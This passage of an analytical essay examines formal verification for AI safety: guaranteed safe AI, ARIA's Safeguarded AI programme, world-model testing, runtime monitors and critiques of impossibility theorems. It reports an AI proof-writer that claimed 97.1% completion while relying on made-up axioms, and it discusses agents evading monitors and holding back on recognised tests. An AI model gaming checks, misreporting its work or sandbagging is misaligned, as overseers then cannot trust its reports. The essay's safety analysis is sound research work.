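Bugs from the four main cases fit into the five categories as follows. A bug counts as an unverified part if the fix is in code that has no proof, and as a false assumption if the model used in the proof left something out.

| Cause | Distributed systems | CompCert | Wi-Fi | Cryspen's libraries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False assumption | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong specification | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
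| Unverified part | 10 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 25 |
| Wrong proof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty checker | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The table leaves out a few CompCert crashes that Yang and colleagues did not explain. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, the proofs about Verdi assumed that its shim layer worked, so each shim bug also made an assumption false. If someone had run the checker, the one wrong proof would have been in a different row or would never have reached users.

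About two thirds of the bugs were in unverified parts, but future failures may be distributed differently. The counts depend on what researchers looked for, and faults in ordinary code are easier to notice than a missing assumption. The counts also ignore severity. The one Wi-Fi flaw among them led to attacks on every device that Vanhoef tested.

### Does the record carry over to AI?

The best results came from components with a clear job, such as translating C correctly. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, a 2025 study, interviewed 29 people who verify software. They reported that specifications became intractable when the desired behaviour was ambiguous, and that verification suited self-contained code that rarely changes. A language model meets neither condition, because nobody has a precise definition of a harmless answer and developers keep retraining the model. The record therefore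 supports proofs about the software around a model, like the invoice program, much more than proofs about the model itself.

People can adapt to get around a proof's assumptions. Most of the bugs in the distributed systems needed a rare event, such as a crash at the wrong moment, to cause a failure. The Wi-Fi attacker could make a message get lost on demand, and the first fixes held for about a year. An assumption's long record of holding is therefore weak evidence that it will hold against someone who gains by breaking it. Fonseca and colleagues' redundancy argument is weaker against an attacker for the same reason, because the attacker can search for an error that the specification misses. Fonseca and colleagues note that the correctness of verification tools matters more if the programmer is an adversary.

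The programmer may now be an AI system. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an early version of a proof-writing system that reported completing 97.1% of its task. An audit found that 11 of its "proofs" relied on axioms it had made up and that 5 more broke neighbouring modules. The system's instructions had included rules against cheating, which the developers later replaced with mechanical checks where possible. AI-written specifications can also be wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an AI agent whose code met every proof obligation but was correct only for the smallest version of an encryption scheme.

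A proved property, like the invoice program's cap, still holds against people who adapt, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. The 2020 Wi-Fi proof allows for an attacker who controls the whole network, and CompCert's proof covers programs written specifically to confuse the compiler. An attacker therefore has to look for something the proof's model omits. For example, a fraudster who learns of the $10,000 cap can send invoices for $9,900. The firm's estimate of at most ten wrong payments a month could then be too low, because it came from invoices whose senders didn't know about the cap.

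## How can the assumptions behind a safety proof be tested?

To test the assumption that at most ten payments a month are wrong, the invoice firm needs evidence about the people who send invoices, and it has to keep that evidence current. Further proofs about the program that caps payments can't test this assumption.

A proof that covers more of the world needs more premises like this one. The proof of the cap covers a short program and assumes little about anything else. A proof that wrong payments never cost more than $100,000 a month would need a world model of the forgers, the suppliers and the bank. The firm could trust that proof only as far as it trusted the model.

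### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI researchers want proofs of this second kind. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. The 17 authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their guarantee has three components:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
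2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, or a reliable limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The world model corresponds to the facts *K* in Michael Jackson's scheme, and the safety specification corresponds roughly to the requirement *R*. The AI system can remain a black box. In one version, the system submits a proof with each proposed action, and a small trusted program called a gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the action if the check fails.

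Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0 to level 5. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited it, and at level 4, someone has formally verified that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the property holds in every possible world. The cap on each payment comes close to level 5 because it holds whatever the agent requests, but it still assumes working hardware.

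Some researchers think tests alone can't give enough assurance. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. They also cite bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of theory, because steel, building codes and inspections improved over the same period.

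### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has backed these ideas with £59 million. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. Its original aim, set out in a thesis in early 2024, was to show that AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

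The plan has changed a lot since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains in an interview that he cancelled the planned funding for a team to train specialised AI for the work because frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. It then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Nora Ammann became director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser.

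In the new *Safeguarded AI* thesis (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now builds open-source tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs at once, and it will end in late 2027. A funding call that closed on 1 July invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. By September, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed the programme under a new heading, "Trust Everything, Everywhere", and marked funding as open.

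Cybersecurity is an easier place to start because engineers design a program's surroundings, such as its processor and network protocols, and can often describe them exactly. Ammann notes that an earlier American programme put verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, on real vehicles such as a manned helicopter, and they held up under sustained attack by testers. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and doesn't say that world modelling failed. But the programme will now produce less evidence than planned about whether anyone can model a power grid well enough to rely on a proof about it. Some of the physical projects continue, including one on drug supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry before building its models.

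### Comparing predictions with the real system

The most direct test of a world model is to compare its predictions with what happens. Suppose that in each trial the model predicts a range, and the trial counts as a failure if the real value falls outside it. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

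(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when the failure rate is small, its 95% upper bound after *n* clean trials is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials the bound is about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 clean trials in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Reaching 99% confidence in the same bound takes about 4,600 clean trials, hence the 4,602 tests in Littlewood and Wright's example. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the 95% bound to about 1 in 630.

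A self-driving car would have to cover three million miles without needing its test driver to establish with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in a million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues write that after a million such miles the rate is probably below that level, but a car that failed an average of once per million miles would have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure.

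An error rate for the world model can then feed into a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a plan of *n* steps that provably meets its specification in the model, where the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The plan then succeeds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Combining this with the 3/*n* bound shows how many clean comparisons a proof about a plan of a given length needs:

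| Clean comparisons of model and reality | 95% bound on error per step | Guaranteed success, 100-step plan | Guaranteed success, 1,000-step plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

The proof is perfect in every row. For a plan ten times as long, developers need ten times as many clean comparisons to keep the same guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a short period at a time, which makes each proof easier. But ten approvals of 100 steps still give the firm 1,000 chances of error, unless someone checks for errors between periods and can correct them.

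Good predictions can also be the wrong kind of evidence when a safety argument depends on causes. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains that a model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, while a safety engineer needs to know what happens if visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades. The invoice firm could also mistake a correlation for a cause. Suppose its records show that payments approved by a manager are almost never wrong. If managers approved only a few invoices a day and read them carefully, the pattern would predict well until the firm sent them every invoice and left them ten seconds for each. To test whether approval would prevent errors under those conditions, the firm would have to try the new arrangement on a sample of invoices.

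Zou, a researcher at the University of York, also observes that assumptions, causal relationships and operating limits often sit outside today's learned models, so a safety engineer has nothing in the model to check them against. She adds that a system's simulator, monitors and safety case may each encode a different idea of acceptable risk. Her article is conceptual, with no experiments, and she presents it as groundwork for a type of model that would represent causes and limits explicitly.

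### When a clean record stops counting

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations in which the system will be used. Three thousand invoices from one supplier, all on the same template, are closer to one trial than to 3,000 independent ones.

Even a good sample goes out of date when conditions change. Suppose the firm's model passes 3,000 trials on ordinary invoices, and later 5% of invoices are of a new, untested kind. The trials support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the error rate for ordinary invoices, but the model could fail on every new one. The overall bound is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05, or about 1 in 20. To keep it below 2 in 1,000, the firm would have to limit untested invoices to about 1 in 1,000. A system's success can also change the conditions it operates in. Dalrymple and colleagues mention research suggesting that people may drive more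 aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, which would make the cars' earlier safety record less relevant. They expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations and advise developers to assume that conditions will change.

A capable system adds another difficulty because it chooses which situations arise. Suppose the world model is wrong about one possible action in 1,000. An agent acting at random would encounter an error about once in 1,000 actions. An agent that compares 3,000 options before each action has a 95% chance of considering at least one the model is wrong about, by the same arithmetic that gives the 3/*n* bound. If the error makes that option look better than it is, the agent will tend to choose it, even if it has no bad intentions. For instance, an agent rewarded for settling bills quickly might find that the fastest way to pay is with a company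 card saved on a supplier's website. If the world model treats those payments as passing through the program, the verifier approves the plan.

So an error rate measured on typical actions may be a poor guide to the model's errors on the actions a strong optimiser selects. The firm could instead let the agent search, then test the model on the agent's preferred actions by trying them in an isolated copy of the payment system. This is better evidence, but it covers only one agent at one level of skill, and a more capable successor may find errors that this one missed. An agent that recognised the copy as a test could also hold back its best options.

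### Models that allow more than reality does

Predictions don't have to be exact to support a safety proof. For example, a model can predict that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting its value. Engineers call a model a sound overapproximation if it permits every behaviour that can really occur, along with some that can't. Anything they prove about all the permitted behaviours is also true of the real ones.

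Dalrymple and colleagues would use this for people, because nobody can write a model of a person that is both readable and accurate. The world model would specify a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. One observation outside the set refutes the model. If *n* observations in a row fall inside it, they give a 3/*n* upper bound on how often the model will be wrong in similar conditions.

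A proof that assumes less about forgers can be less useful. The invoice firm could drop its estimate of ten wrong payments and use a model in which any invoice might be forged. The $100,000 limit would then follow only if the program released at most $100,000 a month in total. That proof would need no premise about forgers, but a firm with monthly bills of $2 million couldn't pay most of them. If the firm raised the total to $2 million, the proved limit on losses would also be $2 million, which is too high to be useful. To get a useful guarantee, the firm has to assume something about forgers, and that assumption needs testing.

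### Staying within the tested domain

Another approach keeps the model unchanged and restricts the cases the system handles. The firm could let the agent pay only suppliers the firm has dealt with for a year and send every other invoice to a clerk. The 3,000 clean trials would then be representative of the cases the agent handles, unless someone hacked an old supplier's email account.

A safety proof can avoid relying on a prediction about harm if the system is restricted to actions already judged safe. Steve Omohundro defends the idea of a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't make dangerous sequences. He doesn't expect software to work out whether an arbitrary sequence is harmful, so a biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. Safety would then depend on the board's judgement of the biology as well as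 on the proof. This is a sensible division, although the list has to be long enough for researchers to want the machine.

For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a full specification for listed scenarios and a smaller core specification for everything else. This requires a way to detect when the car has left the listed scenarios.

### Monitors and fallbacks

ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed at Carnegie Mellon University, generates such a detector from the proof's own model. It works as follows:

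1. Engineers model the controller and the physics of a machine and prove that the machine, as modelled, never reaches an unsafe state.
2. ModelPlex derives from the model a formula relating the measurements at one moment to those at the next. If the formula is true, the model allows that change.
3. A small program evaluates the formula again and again while the machine runs.
4. If the formula is false, the program hands control to a fallback, such as emergency braking.

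A machine-checked argument connects the formula to the model. As long as every check passes, the real machine is behaving as the model allows, so the safety theorem applies to this run. The engineers no longer have to assume that the model always fits, but they still have to assume that the sensors are accurate and that the model includes everything that matters to safety.

A monitor may detect a false assumption too late to prevent an accident. Suppose a car's world model assumes that full braking always cuts its speed by at least 6 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second the car then needs at most about 33 metres to stop, so the proof holds even if the car starts braking only 40 metres from an obstacle. On ice the brakes cut its speed by only 2 metres per second every second, and the car needs 100 metres. A monitor that compares speeds a tenth of a second apart measures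 a drop of 0.2 metres per second where the model predicts at least 0.6, so it detects the problem almost at once, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 15 metres per second.

ModelPlex can build in a margin for disturbances, but engineers have to state how large the disturbances can get, which is another assumption. Alternatively, the car can monitor something that changes earlier, such as road temperature, and keep a 100-metre gap until it has confirmed its grip. The invoice firm has a longer delay. If a genuine supplier complains only after 30 days that its money went elsewhere, a monitor that counts wrong payments will be a month out of date.

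The fallback also needs its own argument. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car, so they ask for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. Ammann describes an arrangement called black-box simplex, in which the verifier doesn't have to show that the advanced controller is safe in the long run. Before each step, it checks only that the backup could still rescue the system afterwards. If not, the backup takes over immediately. This shortens the proof to a couple of steps at a time, but the proof then depends more heavily on the model used to predict what the backup can rescue. No backup can undo some actions, such as a payment that the bank can't reverse.

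Monitors work best against accidents, because an agent that knows which quantities the firm measures could, in principle, find a harmful plan that keeps them all in range. The Wi-Fi attackers did something similar when they replayed a genuine message that each device correctly accepted.

### The dispute over world models

Ammann considers the criticisms by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds the most substantive the proposal has received. Both accept that formal verification is useful for software but doubt that it can support guarantees about AI systems in the physical world. The argument depends on a few premises.

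Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbol systems, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally checked the lander's software, but about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes only a fifth of the risk to software. Omohundro replies that the known laws of physics account for everything that happens in ordinary conditions on Earth. He may well be right, but engineers calculate with approximations instead of those laws. Each approximation suits one kind of problem, such as airflow or friction, and is usually fitted to measurements. A proof needs limits on the errors of these approximations, and people can rarely compute such limits from the fundamental laws.

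**Does the model need complete data?** Dickson thinks that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a human body in detail. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann answers that a guarantee doesn't need that much precision. To show that a virus can't infect people, she would compare every protein it codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair could let it enter a cell. She accepts that this overapproximation would also reject some useful gene therapies.

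Her answer meets the objection about data, but the test is a sound overapproximation only if entry through those proteins is the only way to cause harm. Dickson mentions another way, inserting DNA into human cells by gene editing, and a toxin can cause harm without a virus. The list of ways to cause harm has to be complete, as the list of hazards did in Holloway's safety case, and more computing power doesn't make the list complete.

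Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is that a world model only moves the problem. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that a developer with a world model, a specification and a verifier still has to convince him that the model matches reality. He would rather the developer spent the time directly on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate world models are possible.

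The reply about explicitness is good, and Ammann's new thesis builds on it. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is funding tools that reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker because an attacker needs a model that is accurate about only one plan, while a defender needs one that covers every plan the attacker might choose. The defender also cannot audit a model inside a neural network, even if it is accurate.

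Threat modelling and formal modelling overlap. Both begin with a list of what could happen, and a formal model lets a computer work out the consequences of that list in more combinations than people can check. This is useful when people know the rules but struggle to work out how they interact, as in a processor or perhaps an electricity grid, but much less useful when they are unsure of the rules themselves, as they are with forgers.

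Dickson and Ammann disagree about how strong a guarantee must be. Dickson says that a DNA machine with a 1% chance of making a pathogen would be of little interest, since malicious users would keep trying. He thinks that even a guarantee with 50% confidence would take nearly as much modelling as one close to certainty. Ammann replies that guarantees come in many strengths and that short-term ones are useful. Dickson's argument is stronger where someone can repeat an attack, since 300 independent attempts with a 1% chance each will succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Ammann's is stronger in a setting like a power grid with a working backup, where nobody is choosing the worst case and a failure is recoverable.

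Hatfield-Dodds has also remarked that run-time monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. This is a fair comment on the word "guarantee". The verifier shows only that the system is safe if the world model holds, and the monitor checks part of that condition.

A buyer can use a laptop to check a proof about a DNA synthesiser, but Dickson asks how the buyer would know that the physical synthesiser matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defect or hidden back door. With an AI product reached over the internet, the buyer can't inspect anything. Ammann proposes combining proofs with cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. In her 2026 thesis, she still lists this among the open problems and says that adapting existing techniques will take further work.

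Dickson accepts that AI can help with theorem proving, but he doubts that it will soon help write models and specifications, because many experts have already spent decades on those models. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and find gaps in them while people audit the result. Since then, progress has been fastest in theorem proving, where both agree that AI can help. ARIA cancelled its machine-learning work because it expected general-purpose models to acquire the necessary skills. Its new thesis leaves open how far AI tools will extend formal methods beyond cybersecurity.

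Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates describe guaranteed safe AI as suited to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss its feasibility, but as necessary for frontier AI when they discuss why it matters. Ammann's account of its scope partly supports him. She doesn't think it suits chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation, and she recommends it for fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. But she also argues that many narrow applications could together reduce the damage a dangerous AI or a criminal could do, for example by closing security holes in critical infrastructure.

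## Do impossibility theorems show that AI cannot be made safe?

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds doubt that proofs can guarantee much about AI in the physical world. Some researchers go further and argue that mathematics rules out such guarantees, whatever tools engineers build. They too join a proof to informal claims, and the join is easier to examine if one writes the argument in three lines:

1. The theorem, with its exact conditions.
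2. The bridge premise, that a real AI system or situation meets those conditions.
3. The informal conclusion, in the words its defenders use.

Arguments about AI sometimes misapply impossibility theorems in two ways that an example from geometry illustrates. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts. This doesn't mean that a carpenter can't divide a right angle into thirds. The bridge premise, that carpenters have only those tools, is false because they also own protractors. The theorem also rules out only a method that works for every angle, and a compass and ruler are enough for a right angle.

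### Rice's theorem

Most of these arguments start from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It covers any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Rice proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program has the property. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

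The proof uses an earlier result of Alan Turing's, that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem. (If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that asks the checker about itself and then does the opposite.)

Take the property "never releases a payment above $10,000", and suppose a checker could decide it for every program. To find out whether some program M stops on an input *w*, write a new program N that handles every payment request in two steps:

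1. Run M on *w*, releasing nothing in the meantime.
2. If M stops, release $20,000.

If M runs forever, N never releases anything, so it has the property. If M stops, N releases $20,000, so it doesn't. The checker's answer about N would settle whether M stops. No program can settle that in every case, so the checker can't exist. The same construction works for other properties, with a different behaviour in step 2.

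N is a strange program that no engineer would put between an agent and a bank. M could, for instance, search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. N would then be safe only if no such number exists, a question mathematicians have tried to settle since 1742.

### From the theorem to AI

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to an AI far more intelligent than any person. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to alignment, treated as the question of whether a model's outputs always satisfy a given test. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies it to systems that rewrite their own code.

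| | Theorem | Bridge premise | Informal conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | No program can decide, for every program and input, whether running it will harm people | A superintelligence could run any program on any input, and containing it means predicting harm in every case | Nobody can contain a superintelligence |
| Melo and colleagues | No program can decide, for every AI model, whether its outputs always pass the test | Developers who check a model after building it face an arbitrary program | Developers should build alignment into the design |
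| Gumbau Mezquita | No program can decide, for every version of certain self-modifying systems, whether the next version will keep a safety property | General AI must be able to run any computation and rewrite itself without restriction | Real generality and verifiable safety can't go together |

The theorems in the table are all close relatives of Rice's, and the doubtful steps are in the other two columns.

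### Harm as a command

Alfonseca and colleagues build a program that runs another program and then calls a command named HarmHumans(). The first program does harm only if the second one stops, so predicting harm in every case would solve the halting problem. Their strict definition of containment requires a controller to block the AI when it would do harm and allow it otherwise. In their construction, the controller decides before the AI runs.

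A controller that also blocks some harmless actions fails this definition, but it could still keep people safe. The invoice program, for example, also refuses genuine payments above its cap. In the paper's own model, harm happens only when the AI calls HarmHumans(), so a controller that ran the AI and refused that one command would prevent all harm without predicting anything. This wouldn't work in reality because harm doesn't come as a labelled command, but the model leaves out the difficulty of recognising harm.

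The paper's text is more qualified than its title. Alfonseca and colleagues write that "no single algorithm can find a solution for an arbitrary instance" of the problem, and that at best people will have to accept a small but positive error rate. Their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, called containment impossible in principle, and by 2021 they had narrowed this to "total containment".

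They also anticipate the reply that engineers verify programs every day. They argue that verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would need general-purpose code and take the state of the world as its input. No theorem supports this claim about what a useful superintelligence must be like. They also understate what verification can do. CompCert's proofs cover all of the infinitely many programs that the compiler's verified stages translate.

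Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem covers only properties of a program's inputs and outputs, and that containment may not be one. A machine could write a secret in its memory and erase it without ever outputting it, and an observer watching the memory would still learn the secret. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether containment is decidable. He is right about that, but he also suspects that containment is undecidable, and the halting problem probably makes it so. If a program writes the secret in memory once some other program stops, deciding whether the secret stays contained would require deciding whether the other program stops.

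### A program designed to be provable

The main reply to all these arguments is that a theorem about deciding every program leaves open a proof about one program. Here is the core of the invoice program:

- If the requested amount is at most $10,000, release it.
- Otherwise, release nothing.

Each request falls under one of the two lines, and neither releases more than $10,000, which proves that the limit holds for every amount and every agent. No checker can decide this property for all programs, but it is easy to prove for this one because someone wrote the program to be easy to check.

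The same principle applies to longer programs, though they need more work. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) describes the usual method, using the example of the sandbox (isolated environment) involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Engineers prove that the program starts in a safe state and that every step from a safe state leads to another safe state. Together, these show that the program is safe for every input and any number of steps.

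Melo and colleagues make the same reply and propose a general construction. It combines any model that always stops with a judge function that marks each output as acceptable or not. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default that the judge accepts, so the system's outputs always pass the judge, however the model works inside. For agents, which run a model in a loop and might never stop, they add a limit on the number of steps.

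This construction settles the theoretical question, but Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge. A judge for payments needs only one comparison, though it would still let through fraud split into small payments.

*Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) rejects the whole reply, arguing that Rice's theorem applies even to a set containing a single program because a proof about that program still has to establish a claim about all inputs. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. For one program, the answer is either yes or no, so one of two trivial programs, "print yes" or "print no", decides the question. A question can be undecidable only over an infinite collection of programs. Proofs that cover all inputs to a single program also exist, such as the one for the CompCert compiler.

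*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) gives a better objection. It shows how to defeat any particular verifier by constructing a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code. If the verifier certifies that the program has some property, the program violates that property. Otherwise, the program satisfies it. A verifier that never makes false claims can't certify this program, so the program has the property.

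Even here, a verifier can be safe to rely on without being able to approve every safe program. If it rejects a program that would have been fine, a cautious firm doesn't deploy it, which reduces usefulness but not safety.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can certify one fixed system at one moment. But he argues that if a system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can decide in general whether the next version will still be safe. He infers that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

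The inference is too strong. Suppose developers retrain the invoice agent every night but never change the program that caps its payments. The system's behaviour changes daily as the agent approves different invoices, but it never releases more than $10,000 at a time. One proof of that limit covers every version. The theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that a modification can turn a safe system into an unsafe one.

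Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that limiting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement. So the dispute is mostly about whether a system with one part it can't rewrite still counts as general. If "general" means free to rewrite everything, his conclusion nearly follows from the definition, and a company can decline to build such a system. The company would then have to show that its agent can't alter the cap, which depends on passwords and network access.

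He also argues against Melo and colleagues, who point out that every question about a finite, halting system is decidable. He argues that engineers would need a guarantee for all possible hardware, and that a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot rules this out. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it is true in all finite structures. But a developer needs to prove only one statement, and the two-line proof about the cap holds however much memory the computer has.

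Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only part of a system's behaviour, so some system will always pass and then misbehave on an input it didn't inspect. This is true of tests, but a proof works from the program's code, so a two-line proof can cover infinitely many amounts.

### Trained systems

The reply is weaker for systems that nobody designed to be provable, such as large language models, because they have too many possible inputs to check one by one, not because of undecidability. As Melo and colleagues point out, a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic to produce an answer, so it always stops, and developers could in principle check every input. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), which proves a new impossibility theorem for programs that screen AI agents, also allows exact checking when inputs have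 a fixed length. But a page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, has 2^24,000 possible versions, a number with more than 7,000 digits.

A shorter proof might exist, but finding one with the step-by-step method requires a fact that stays true throughout the run. Programmers who verify their software know such facts because they designed the software around them. The developers of a trained network don't know which facts about its billions of adjusted numbers, if any, would make a proof work.

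*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* notes that an unsafe program cannot be proved safe, since an exploit exists and someone's search will find it. Some safe programs cannot be proved safe either, because some true statements of this kind have no proof in a given formal system. The claim that a chatbot never gives a harmful answer seems far more likely to be false than to be true but unprovable, given how quickly users got around ChatGPT's safety measures.

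Developers can put a judge around the chatbot, as the firm put a cap around its agent, and Melo and colleagues cite filters that already work this way. But nobody can write "harmful answer" as a short formula, so the judge is usually another trained network. The proof then shows that the judge accepts every answer the system gives, which remains true even when a user tricks the judge into accepting a harmful one.

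### The cost of agreement

Another kind of theorem doesn't rule out alignment but puts a minimum price on it. Aran Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) models alignment as a conversation. *N* participants, human and AI, start with different beliefs about *M* objectives and exchange messages until, with high probability, they agree to within a small error *ε*. In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to

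*M* × *N*² × log(1/*ε*)

This holds even if every participant reasons perfectly with unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that aligning an AI to "all human values" is intractable.

With one person, one AI, 1,000 objectives and an error of 0.001, the formula gives about 40,000 bits, leaving aside the unknown constant factor. That is 5 kilobytes, or a couple of pages of text. On this bound alone, alignment requires a large number of bits only if the number of separate objectives is enormous.

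Under extra assumptions about how the participants communicate, a further bound grows with *M* × *N*² × *D*, where *D* is the number of distinguishable states of the world that matter to the objectives. A hundred yes-or-no features give about 10³⁰ states, far more than the number of bits in any model's training data. For participants with limited computing power, who learn by sampling, the resources needed can grow exponentially with *D*. Nayebi also proves upper bounds close to the lower ones, so agreement is possible in the model but can require very large resources.

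Applying these bounds to real AI requires two premises. The first is that the worst case is a fair guide to real cases. Nayebi argues that if alignment is hard for ideal reasoners, it will be at least as hard for real ones. This argument addresses the reasoners but not the objectives. In the worst case, agreeing about one state gives no information about another. Human values are more regular, so someone who knows that stealing from a shop is wrong needs few extra bits to learn about stealing from a warehouse. A model may also learn much of this regularity from its training text. Nayebi answers that the bits still have to come from somewhere, which is true, but developers already bear the cost of training on that text.

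The other premise is that safety requires agreement, but the invoice agent could disagree with the firm about everything and still be unable to release more than $10,000 at once. Nayebi draws a similar lesson, advising developers to choose a small set of objectives for each use, or a modest general one such as letting people correct the AI and switch it off. I would put more weight on this kind of theorem than on undecidability, because it shows which quantities to keep small.

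### Several theorems at once

Public arguments often compress these steps. One post on a discussion forum cites Rice's theorem, Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Conant–Ashby theorem in a single sentence, as proof that nobody can have absolute control of general-purpose AI or verify its safety universally. By the end, it has concluded that provable safety is a computational impossibility and that pursuing it delays necessary reforms. The three-line test takes each theorem separately:

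| Theorem | Bridge premise the conclusion needs | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Rice: no program can decide a property of outputs for every program | Developers must be able to verify any AI whatever | They need to verify the one they deploy |
| Gödel: any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unproved | The safety of the AI in question is one of those statements | Nobody has shown this for any real system |
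| Conant–Ashby: the simplest of the best possible regulators gives one fixed response to each state of the system it regulates | A safety check must be as complex as the AI | Many states can share a response |

An overseer does not always have to match an AI in complexity, although Conant and Ashby's summary of their 1970 result, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", sounds as if it does. A thermostat regulates a room with countless possible temperatures by switching the heating on or off. Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar leap when he argues that only another general AI could adequately supervise a general AI. A few lines of code are an adequate supervisor for the single property "no payment above $10,000".

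The post also cites Melo and colleagues to support the impossibility claim. They prove that alignment is undecidable for an arbitrary AI, but their main conclusion is that developers can build provably aligned systems.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* also cites both Gödel and Turing, and argues that any sufficiently powerful AI will show "irreducible and unpredictable behavior". The theorems imply that some questions about a sufficiently expressive system have no general method of solution, but it doesn't follow that these include the questions people care about. Modern spreadsheet software, for example, can express any computation given enough memory, yet accountants routinely predict what it will do.

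None of this makes the post's practical advice wrong. The post recommends layered defences, an allowance for remaining risk, and small components that engineers can formally verify. Even without the three theorems, a reader could accept all of that because of the practical weaknesses the post also lists, such as poisoned training data and tampered hardware.

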